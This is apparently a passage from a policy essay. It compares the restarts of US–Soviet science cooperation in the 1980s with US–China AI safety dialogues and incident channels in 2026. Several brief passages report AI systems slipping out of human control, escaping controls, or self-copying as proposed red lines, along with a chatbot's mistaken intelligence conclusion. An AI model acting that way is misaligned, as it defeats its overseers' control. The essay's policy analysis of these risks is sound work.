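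Having an old text to renew seems to have mattered even less. The American proposals for following up the Reykjavik plan included transportation, where a renewal had been nearly ready in 1983, as well as maritime search and rescue and radio navigation, where the governments were negotiating agreements for the first time. The governments had concluded all three by 1 June 1988, according to the joint statement from the Moscow summit (Reagan Library (1988)). Basic science, which was also among the proposals, was still unfinished.

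An easy subject probably helped the three completed agreements more than an old draft did. All three covered practical subjects that caused little alarm about technology. State Department officials expected the rescue agreement to be straightforward, and they thought transportation was less likely than space or basic science to attract objections over technology transfer. In radio navigation, Soviet specialists had already written that American standards were the most sensible to use.

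The comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one remnant, because all these cases involved the same two governments in the same few years, and Washington had chosen which agreements to keep. But the wait for the governments to be ready was equally long in both basic science and space, so political unwillingness cannot easily explain why basic science then took 19 months longer to reach a signed agreement.

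### Why basic science took longest

The 1972 science and technology agreement had eleven working groups, on subjects including physics, microbiology, corrosion and electrometallurgy. The White House science office and the Soviet State Committee for Science and Technology directed them through a joint commission. In ten years, more than 1,000 American scientists took part in over 400 activities, which led to about 3,000 publications. These figures come from *Soviet Perspectives on a New US-USSR Scientific Cooperation Agreement*, a late 1987 CIA paper in the National Security Archive.

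Catherine Ailes, an analyst at the research organisation SRI International, and the consultant Arthur Pardee evaluated the agreement in a 1986 book. Carey reviewed it under the title *Science, Technology and Superpowers*. He wrote that a few working groups started quickly and did respectable work, but several had little to show by the end, and the lapse stopped some late starters. He thought the programme was vulnerable from the beginning because political leaders had announced it at a summit and used science for their own purposes.

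The agreement was therefore in a weak position before it lapsed. American reviewers had found useful results in almost every field, but the CIA paper reported that the Soviet Union had gained much more overall. The space agreement had a better reputation. In an early 1984 paper held in the Reagan Library, State Department officials called it one of the few agreements whose benefits had clearly favoured the United States.

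Some of the arrangements that survived made a replacement less urgent. The memorandum between the National Bureau of Standards and the Soviet Academy remained in force, and physicists carried out long joint experiments with high-energy particles under the atomic energy agreement in 1983–84. In talking points written in January 1986 for a meeting with Shevardnadze, American officials acknowledged that separate agreements now covered many of the old subjects, but gave physics as an example of a remaining gap. Surviving arrangements can keep specialists in contact and still weaken the case for a new umbrella agreement.

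Basic science also lacked an agency-level arrangement like the one between NASA and the Soviet Academy. The National Science Foundation had managed much of the old programme but had no direct link with the Academy until 1989, according to the foundation's description of a grant, reproduced by Grantome (1990). When the umbrella agreement lapsed, the foundation had no lower-level agreement under which to continue the work.

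State Department officials correctly expected a slow bureaucracy, but they did not foresee how slow this agreement would be. In January 1986 they thought resistance to it inside the American government would be relatively easy to manage. The National Science Foundation had already told COMEX, a government committee that reviewed exchanges, that it was interested.

#### The dispute over what counted as basic

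The two sides held exploratory talks in Moscow on 5 and 6 October 1987. The State Committee for Science and Technology, which had run the Soviet side of the 1972 agreement, led the Soviet delegation. It first asked for the old combination of basic science and applied technology, but the Americans wanted only basic science.

Many of the Soviet proposals concerned fields in which the Soviet Union admitted it was behind, such as membrane technology. The Soviet press had recently carried a complaint that researchers in this field could not make realistic forecasts because they did not know what was happening in the West. The delegation also wanted to do joint research through new national complexes that combined research with production. Some of these complexes had ties to the defence industry.

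CIA analysts thought Moscow mainly wanted help modernising its economy. They expected Soviet intelligence services to exploit any agreement, but did not think military gain was the main reason for the talks, since Moscow already had other ways to acquire sensitive technology.

Soviet leaders, for their part, feared becoming permanently dependent on Western research. They were also worried because a nuclear physicist from the Academy had defected in December 1984 during a long visit to an American laboratory. Under new rules, a second scientist chosen by Soviet officials would accompany any leading scientist invited to the United States.

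The Soviet delegation reluctantly accepted the American limit, but the analysts expected the Soviets to keep testing what counted as "basic". They also thought Gorbachev might sign before the two sides had agreed on the fields of research, because he wanted the political benefit. The space negotiators had avoided much of this difficulty by agreeing on sixteen named projects, since it was easier to decide whether to exchange data on Venus than to define basic science.

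Signing still took time after the two sides agreed on the general limit. A ten-person Soviet delegation went to Washington to negotiate in May 1988, according to another grant record, Grantome (1988). At the Moscow summit a few weeks later, Reagan and Gorbachev told their negotiators to speed up. The governments signed on 8 January 1989, according to the preamble of a later agreement reproduced by the Marine Mammal Commission.

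That was twelve days before Reagan left office. The CIA had expected Gorbachev to want an agreement with Reagan in particular, so the end of his presidency may have served as a deadline. The reasons for the 1988 delay remain uncertain, and the Reagan Library lists the White House folders on the agreement as closed.

#### A slow start after the signing

On 6 May 1989 officials signed two more agreements that let scientists submit joint proposals. One, between the National Science Foundation and the Soviet Academy, covered eight disciplines, including mathematics and science policy. The foundation could now support projects that scientists designed themselves and that won a competitive review.

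Pennisi reported in *Grass-Roots Approach To U.S.-Soviet Joint Science Will Sprout Slowly* that researchers had to find their own partners and funding, which many Soviet scientists were not used to doing. Foundation officials who toured Soviet institutes heard doubts about how such a system would work and whether it would help.

The new joint commission held its first meeting in Washington on 19 and 20 April 1990, almost eight years after the old agreement lapsed. Its agenda included the barrier between the Soviet Academy and the universities, which made it harder for Americans to work with both. The new design may well have produced better projects than the old one, but the two governments had to build much of it from nothing.

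### Which remnants helped most

The next table ranks the remnants by how much they seem to have helped a restart. The order of the first three is a matter of judgement, because the fastest cases usually had more than one of them.

| Rank | Remnant | Best evidence | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People in post | The seismic project started within about four months with no old agreement or working group | Many of the same people had known each other since 1983 without starting such a project |
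| 2 | Agency-level arrangements | Space had one and moved much faster than basic science | The 1971 arrangement supported a continuing series of joint flights only in biology and medicine |
| 3 | Independent money | The academies and the seismic project did not have to wait for Congress | The academies still took twenty months to hold their first workshop |
| 4 | Shared data and hardware | Negotiators could put existing work on the 1987 space list | The same work was available in 1985, when Moscow refused to talk |
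| 5 | Multilateral bodies | The joint fusion design grew out of studies in Vienna | The design began more than two years after the leaders' call |
| 6 | Written records | Old texts shortened the drafting of the exchanges agreement | Transportation had a text almost ready, but still took up to 19 months |

Having people in post ranks first because they could make up for other things that were missing, as Velikhov did in the seismic project. There were others like him. According to the National Research Council, in the mid-1980s Gorbachev gathered a group of advisers from the Soviet Academy who were also the Americans' main partners in the interacademy programme.

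This was partly luck, since the Americans could not have known in 1982 which of their contacts would later advise a Soviet leader. Von Hippel, one of those Americans, wrote in 1989 that informal ties formed in an unpromising period had become more important since Gorbachev emerged. His remark fits both explanations, because the contacts came first but could not achieve much until the politics changed.

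The argument for independent funding has the widest support. American agencies, Congress, the National Academy and others carried out more than 25 evaluations of US–Soviet scientific cooperation in the 1970s and early 1980s. The National Research Council summarised their findings and reported that funding had risen and fallen with political relations, and that this had made cooperation less effective. It called steady funding, protected from politics, crucial to future programmes.

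The evaluations assessed how well cooperation worked rather than how quickly it could restart, so they support the ranking only indirectly. The cases provide more direct evidence. The environmental programme shrank without a budget of its own, while the National Academy already had a private grant to spend when cooperation resumed.

The same evaluations found that the best projects had narrow, specific aims and partners of roughly equal ability. This may also help explain why the governments finished the rescue and navigation agreements before the one on basic science.

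Multilateral bodies mainly kept work going, but they could also save time in a restart. In October 1986 the United States suggested that officials plan the rescue and navigation talks during a council meeting of the International Maritime Organization in London. Both countries were already sending delegations there, so neither had to arrange a special visit.

**Written records.** Records rank last for speed, but they may matter more after a longer break. In the 1980s many negotiators had worked on the earlier agreements and could rely on memory as well as files. The National Research Council found that reports on joint projects could influence officials for many years, while people might quickly forget unrecorded talks. It thought this was especially true in Russia, where officials changed often.

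A new agreement could also support later ones. The 1985 exchanges agreement appears in the preamble to a 1988 agreement between the American Institute of Medicine and the Soviet Academy of Medical Sciences, which the National Research Council reprinted.

### The breaks of 2014 and 2022

The United States and Russia signed a new ten-year science and technology agreement in 1993. It was due for renewal in 2003, but American officials held it up because they worried about Russian taxes on project funds and about who would be liable for accidents. An agreement could therefore stall without a political crisis.

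Two much larger breaks followed when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Broad cooperation has not resumed since, so these breaks can show which channels survive but not which would speed up a restart.

The International Space Station survived both. In April 2014 NASA suspended most contacts with the Russian government but exempted the station's operations and multilateral meetings outside Russia that Russians might attend. At the time, NASA had no spacecraft of its own that could carry astronauts to the station and depended on Russian Soyuz flights.

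By 2022 an American company could fly crews to the International Space Station, but the United States and Russia still needed each other to run it. The American side supplied most of its electricity, and the Russian side supplied much of the propulsion that kept it in orbit. In July 2022, five months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the two space agencies agreed to carry each other's crew members. Americans and Russians were still living on the station together at the start of 2026.

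COSPAS–SARSAT also outlasted both breaks. Russia took over the Soviet Union's place in the programme, and the 1988 treaty was still in force in December 2025. Like the station, the programme combines shared hardware, a multilateral agreement and a service that withdrawal would damage. These remnants ranked in the lower half for restarts, but they have the best record of survival.

Programmes that depended on government grants did much worse. The Wilson Center's *From Pugwash to Putin*, an announcement for a talk on Gerson Sher's book, described American scientific programmes with the former Soviet states as having "all but vanished". Sher had helped manage the National Science Foundation's work with Soviet scientists in 1989. His book came out in 2019, so the decline was well advanced before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

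In June 2022 the White House told federal agencies to wind down research with institutions linked to the Russian government. Agencies could finish existing projects but not start new ones in the affected fields. US agreements with the Soviet Union had shrunk in much the same way in the early 1980s.

The academies fall somewhere in between. In 2004 the National Research Council wrote that changes in relations between the governments had barely affected the academies' joint programmes over the previous decade. The White House instruction of 2022 did not bind private institutions, so the American academy could keep its contacts. But it had relied on both federal agencies and private foundations to pay for joint work, and its Russian partner was a state body. The academies could therefore probably keep a channel open more easily than they could run projects through it.

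Personal contacts also weaken the longer a break lasts. The Americans and Soviets who restarted cooperation in the mid-1980s had usually worked together within the previous ten years. A scientist who was 30 when the basic research agreement was signed in 1989 was 63 when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

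## AI safety channels between the United States and China, and what would let them restart

The United States and China have already had one small lapse and restart in their AI talks. Their governments held one round in Geneva in May 2024, then no more until talks resumed in New York in September 2026. They have since agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but by mid-November 2026 neither had publicly explained who would staff it.

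### One meeting in Geneva

At a meeting in California in November 2023, President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI. Delegations from the two countries met on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the Americans, and Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese. The two sides issued no joint text. The White House called the exchange candid and constructive and said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI.

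In August 2024 the two governments discussed holding a second round of talks, but none took place before Biden left office in January 2025. However, each government co-sponsored the other's UN General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024.

Biden and Xi reached their only specific understanding on AI in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement has no expiry date and needs no money, so it cannot lapse in the way an agreement can. It also created no committee and no way to verify compliance, so a later government could only reaffirm the statement.

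### The restart of 2026

The intergovernmental dialogue did not meet in 2025. During Donald Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and Xi agreed to launch new talks on AI safety. Relations were tense at the time. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) cites a White House memorandum, issued before the visit, in which Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies.

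Fudan University (2026) thought the summit had helped to put AI in a more practical framework for talks between the two countries. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* was more cautious about the newly announced channels.

Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had defended distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) as a standard technique during talks that July. Those talks seem to have been separate from the formal dialogue, because five people told Reuters that month to expect AI talks in September (AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026)). On 24 July a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that Beijing was willing to carry out what the leaders had agreed on AI (Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026)).

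The September meeting took place in Manhattan on the 20th. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system of AI incident alerts and that the two sides left chip export controls out of the talks. The Chinese delegation came even though American security agencies had, twelve days earlier, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale.

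China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI, under their economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The ministry may have meant only the first under that mechanism, but its announcement did not describe the meeting as a continuation of the Geneva talks.

A few days later Trump received Xi in Washington, and each government published its own account of the agreement. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House wrote that the countries had "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI, and that the next exchange would be "by November 2026". The Chinese State Council wrote that the two sides agreed "on the establishment of" an AI dialogue and that the next exchange would be "in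 November 2026". Both accounts included a bilateral channel for AI incidents.

The leaders also agreed that their officials would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was meanwhile rejecting AI guardrails in public.

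In New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments had still not said publicly who would run the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

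Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI, and Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence". *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), which reproduces the Chinese state news agency's account, mentions an action plan for the whole relationship but no new round of the AI dialogue. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese news outlet Caixin dated 24 November, Abiri (2026) still described the next round as scheduled for that month.

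The Geneva and Manhattan meetings were 28 months apart. The Manhattan meeting came only four months after the leaders agreed to it in Beijing, although Geneva had left almost nothing to build on. This supports the finding from the 1980s that most of the delay comes from a lack of political will. But arranging a meeting is much easier than restarting joint work, and the two governments had not yet done any joint work on AI.

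The new dialogue is held as part of the trade talks, so it also depends on them. In September the two governments extended their trade truce by only two months, and disputes over AI chips and export controls remained after Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If a tariff dispute ended the trade talks, AI officials could lose their meeting too.

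### The science and technology agreement

The United States and China signed their umbrella agreement on science and technology in January 1979 and usually renewed it every five years. When the term ended in August 2023, Washington agreed only to two six-month extensions while the two sides renegotiated the text. The agreement lapsed on 27 August 2024.

On 13 December 2024 the two governments signed a protocol that amended the agreement and extended it for five years from its expiry in August. The extension retroactively covered a lapse of three and a half months, much as Washington and Moscow had extended their atomic energy agreement after it expired in 1983. Negotiators had kept working throughout, so they had a text nearly ready when the term ended.

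The new version is narrower. The State Department says it covers only basic research between government agencies, adds rules on researchers' safety and equal access to data, and does not support the development of critical and emerging technologies. The US government counts AI among these technologies. The agreement is in force until August 2029, but in its present form it gives AI safety officials little or no basis for cooperation.

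### Scientists and safety institutes

Scientists have met more regularly than governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from China. The group met four times between October 2023 and July 2025, in Britain, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, and published a statement after each meeting. In Beijing, the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction.

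In 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a second track-two dialogue, on AI and national security. John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led it in its early years. It continued after Allen left Brookings in 2022. In October 2026 Brookings hosted a discussion of practical ways to run the new government talks, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

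Government AI safety institutes test advanced models and study their risks. In November 2024, the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, the European Commission and five others formed an international network of these institutes that did not include China. Washington renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and the network dropped the word "safety" from its name that December. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, began work in early 2025. It is a coalition of universities, laboratories and state research bodies, and lacks the authority of a single government agency.

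| Channel | Latest known step | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva dialogue | One meeting, May 2024 | Ended without a second round; a new dialogue took its place |
| Leaders' statement on nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Stands, with no body to follow it up |
| AI dialogue under the trade mechanism | First meeting, September 2026 | Active; next round due in November 2026 |
| AI incident channel | Agreement in principle, September 2026 | No public sign that it is working |
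| Science and technology agreement | Extension to August 2029 | In force; excludes AI development |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Fourth meeting, July 2025 | Active, private |
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | Running since 2019 | Active, private |
| Network of AI safety institutes | New name, December 2025 | Active; founded without China |

### What AI has in place of the old remnants

The quick restarts of the 1980s depended most on officials who were still in their posts, and very few of the officials from the Geneva talks stayed in theirs. Biden's officials left when he did. Responsibility for AI talks also moved to other ministries, with Bessent and the US trade representative negotiating with Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's trade negotiations. Some of the officials who met in Geneva may have briefed their successors, but they no longer led the talks.

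The scientists have more continuity. Yao, who won computer science's Turing Award, has taken part in the International Dialogues from the start, and Xi sent him a letter of praise in 2024. The letter suggests he has some standing with the leadership, though much less than Yevgeny Velikhov had with Gorbachev by 1986.

The United States and China have no agency-level arrangement on AI safety like the one between NASA and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The obvious American candidate is CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, formerly the National Bureau of Standards, whose memorandum with the Soviet Academy outlasted the umbrella agreement. An arrangement between CAISI and the Chinese association could also outlast a broader agreement, but it would need a legal basis. Officials would have to choose, much as in 1985, between the old agreement, a new one and a separate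 memorandum for each project. Because the science and technology agreement now excludes AI, a short memorandum on incidents would probably be the quickest option.

Private charities already support AI safety dialogues, and non-profit groups organise the International Dialogues. Charitable funding does not depend on Congress or on a trade truce. It may be harder to spend in China, where a law in force since 2017 requires foreign non-profit groups to register with the police or work through an approved Chinese partner. A fund in a third country would avoid some of these restrictions if both governments agreed to it beforehand.

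The largest gap is the lack of shared tests. Members of the institutes' network have tested models together, including AI agents in 2025, but without China. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would be a start. Each country can also study the models that the other's companies release for anyone to download. CAISI published tests of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 without needing Chinese help. AI researchers are better off in this respect than American scientists in the 1980s, who could not obtain a Soviet spacecraft to study. But testing a rival's models independently creates no working relationship, and it gives no access to models that the company keeps to itself.

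Several multilateral bodies include both countries. The United States and China both nominated advisers for the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which Bengio chaired. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly global dialogue in August 2025. Unlike COSPAS–SARSAT, none of these runs a service that people would miss the day after it stopped. They could still give American and Chinese specialists a reason to meet in person while bilateral talks are suspended.

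The two governments have put little in writing, issuing separate statements after the Geneva meeting and again after the Washington summit of 2026. The track-two groups have left a better record. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue published a glossary of AI terms in 2024, and the International Dialogues have published their statements in full. Translators and new officials can use these documents without having attended the meetings, but the documents do not record what either government has promised to do in an emergency.

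The Chinese commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* explains why that record matters. Published by 玉渊谭天, a social media account with links to Chinese state television, it suggests settling which events the two governments must report, how soon, what information they must share, and what happens if one of them fails to do so. It argues that without reports the two sides cannot build up a set of cases, and without cases they cannot learn how the risks develop. The cases would also remain useful if the meetings stopped.

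Setting the threshold for reporting an incident will be difficult. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a reposted blog article that calls for some caution, cites a British count of 1,664 incidents by August 2026 in which AI systems slipped out of control, including 306 in July. A channel that carried them all would be useless in an emergency. But if each government reports only what it considers a serious threat to national security, it can withhold any incident it chooses. The article identifies the threshold as the main unsettled dispute.

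The same article recounts a CNN report that an AI chatbot used by an American military analyst earlier in the year wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst rejected the conclusion. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has linked the story to the incident channel. The case would fit the channel awkwardly because no AI system had escaped or attacked anybody, so an incident form written only for runaway models would not cover it.

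### What rivals can discuss without giving away capability

A channel is more likely to survive if security officials have little to object to. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui, Thurnherr and colleagues, 2025) examines whether joint work in a given area could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner the opportunity to do harm. It concludes that research on verification and the development of shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation.

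Verification means checking a claim about an AI system or the computers it runs on. For example, a government might want to confirm that a data centre is not training a model above an agreed size. The rival has to trust the checking method, which is a good reason for the two countries to develop it together. The research can use small models that nobody needs to keep secret. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as the steps to take after an incident, and their content is mostly administrative.

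Tests of dangerous capabilities are harder. To show that a model can help with a cyberattack, a tester may have to describe an attack that works. The rival also learns from the result how strong the model is. The two governments could still compare how they design tests, how often they repeat them and how they decide a result is serious, while keeping their questions and scores private. This seems close to what Bessent had in mind.

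*Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim, Loke and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents in their original languages to find common ground. Both countries' documents expressed concern about unreliable systems and about algorithms whose workings people cannot see. This makes reliability a safe topic for an early meeting, although these documents show only what governments and companies are willing to put in writing.

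Researchers from both countries also helped write the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), after a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Singapore belongs to the institutes' network and has good relations with Beijing. It could act as a third party, with American and Chinese specialists each working with it on the same test, much as American scientists took part in a Soviet comet mission through West Germany and Hungary.

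Incident reporting fits these findings well. A useful first warning can be very short, covering only what kind of system is involved, what it has done, whether it is still running, and whom to call. It need not explain how the model works. The follow-up is more sensitive, because the other side will want to know how the failure happened and whether its own systems have the same weakness.

### An illustration: two channels cut on the same day

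The following example is an illustration, and all its figures are assumptions.

Two rival governments have two AI safety channels. The first is a meeting of ministers every October. The second is a technical group of eight specialists from each country, each paired with a counterpart from the other. The specialists use a shared incident form, and an institution in a third country holds their $3 million fund. On 1 March a military crisis leads both governments to stop all official contact on AI.

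After one month, the ministerial channel looks unharmed because its next meeting is six months away. But the technical group has stopped doing its main job, so if a model in one country started attacking foreign computers in the third week of March, nobody would send the form. Almost everyone in the group is still in their job, and it could resume work the day after the governments lifted the order.

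After two years the position is quite different. Suppose a quarter of the specialists change jobs each year. A working relationship survives only if both people stay, so the expected number of surviving pairs after *t* years is

8 × 0.75²ᵗ.

This gives 7.6 pairs after a month and 2.5 after two years. By then, each country still has four or five of its original eight specialists, but on average fewer than three of them still have their old counterpart in the other country. If the idle fund costs $200,000 a year for an administrator and a secure server, $2.6 million remains, enough for just over two and a half years of renewed work at $1 million a year. The incident form's basic questions still make sense, but it needs new categories because the systems have changed.

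The ministers have missed two meetings. Both may have left office, and their successors inherit a few old communiqués. When the leaders decide to resume the meetings, the steps might take the following number of months.

| Step | Yearly ministerial meeting | Technical channel |
|---|---|---|
| Decide who is responsible | 2 | 0.5, to fill vacancies |
| Agree on subjects | 3 | 1, to update the form |
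| Find money | 2 | 0 |
| Hold the first meeting | 2 | 0.5, by video |
| Begin useful work | 4, to create a technical group | 1, to test the alerts |
| Total | 13 | 3 |

The totals are close to the 12 months that the space agreement took from joint readiness to its first working group, and to the three or four months of the seismic project. The example was designed to match these durations, so it is not further evidence for them, but it can show which assumptions matter. On these figures, the technical channel can be restarted after two years, and the ministerial one only barely can.

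Staff turnover has the largest effect. If half the specialists leave each year, the expected number of surviving pairs falls to 0.5 after two years, and the new members will have a form and a fund but no colleagues who remember using them. A five-year break at the original turnover rate has about the same result.

Deputies would help at little cost. If each specialist had a deputy who also knew both people on the other side, and everyone left independently, the chance that at least one of the two remained after two years would be 1 − (1 − 0.5625)², or about 81 percent. The expected number of seats with an experienced person on both sides would then rise from 2.5 to 5.2. The true gain would be smaller, because a new government might replace a specialist and a deputy together.

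The terms of the order matter too. Specialists who change jobs will lose touch altogether if the governments forbid even private letters, but allowing one test message a month will at least keep addresses and telephone numbers correct.

### Where the comparison with the 1980s is weak

In the 1980s the Soviet partners worked for the state, and many of the Americans worked for NASA, other agencies or universities with government grants. Companies now hold most of the detailed knowledge of advanced AI, so a government can warn its rival only about an incident that a company has noticed, understood and reported. The rescue satellite program did not have this extra step. The companies may worry about customers, lawsuits and share prices as well as national security.

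Companies can also refuse to meet. In July 2026 Chinese AI firms declined to see a visiting group of advisers to the US Congress, according to *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026). Washington was then accusing the Chinese firm Moonshot AI of improperly using the models of its American rival Anthropic. Observers took the refusal as a sign of a new Chinese approach to technology diplomacy. Companies in the two countries do have some common ground. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed a set of safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 alongside Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but signing the same public text does not give engineers at rival firms a way to contact each other.

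AI and its market also change much faster than the subjects of the old exchanges. American and Soviet heart researchers could follow the same patients for years, and measurements of Venus were as useful in 1987 as in 1982. A shared test for AI models may be too easy a year later. Huxiu reports that in September 2025, American models handled 76 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a popular service that gives access to many models. A year later, Chinese models were handling about three times as much as American ones. OpenRouter covers only part of the market, but a delegation that returned after two years would need to work out again which companies mattered.

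When a channel lapses, its old test results lose value quickly, while its definitions, contact lists and procedures stay useful longer. A technical group for AI would need to update its material every few months even during a freeze, perhaps with each side revising its own copy of the incident form. Two years away from the subject would harm such a group more than it harmed the biosatellite teams.

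Safety work can also reveal secrets in a way that COSPAS–SARSAT did not. An AI developer who explains how a model escaped its controls may expose a weakness that the rival can exploit in that model or similar ones. The governments can limit a first report to basic facts, but they will learn less from it. No design removes this problem completely, and security officials will have better grounds to object than some of their predecessors did in the 1980s.

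The comparison still holds for the parts of a channel that depend little on the technology. People in AI forget, change jobs and run out of money, much as people in space science did.

### The objection about leverage

If a government promises to keep a channel open in any crisis, it can no longer threaten to close it. Some officials will see this as giving up leverage, and the 1980s offer some support for that view. The American threat over AIDS research in 1987 probably helped to end a Soviet disinformation campaign. A protected AI channel might also let a rival steal models or hack companies while still benefiting from the dialogue.

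China's suspension of talks with the United States shows the drawbacks of cutting off contact in protest. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other fields, including climate and drugs. The United States did not change its policy on Taiwan. Climate talks resumed after Biden and Xi met that November, but senior military contacts did not resume until they met again in California a year later. In February 2023, while those contacts were still suspended, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon over the Atlantic. China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary, so the military channel was unavailable for the kind of incident it was meant to handle.

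A government that closes a channel also loses what it was learning through it. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials made this argument for the new AI talks, expecting them to give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn similar things about the United States. The argument is weaker if one side learns much more than the other, as American critics believed was the case in the old scientific exchanges.

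How much leverage a channel offers depends on who wants it more. Joint research or access to test methods may be a benefit that one side can grant or withhold. The receiver needs an incident alert most, but sending one also protects the sender. If an American model is attacking Chinese hospitals, Washington gains nothing by hiding it, because Beijing might think the attack is deliberate. A government that threatened to stop sending such warnings would be endangering itself, so its rival would have little reason to believe the threat.

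The two governments could therefore protect the alert channel, its staff and their fund, and leave the ministerial dialogue and any joint research open to suspension. An angry government could then still cancel something that its public would notice. Requiring six months' notice to withdraw, as in the 1987 space agreement, would let either government leave but keep the warnings going through the first months of a crisis.
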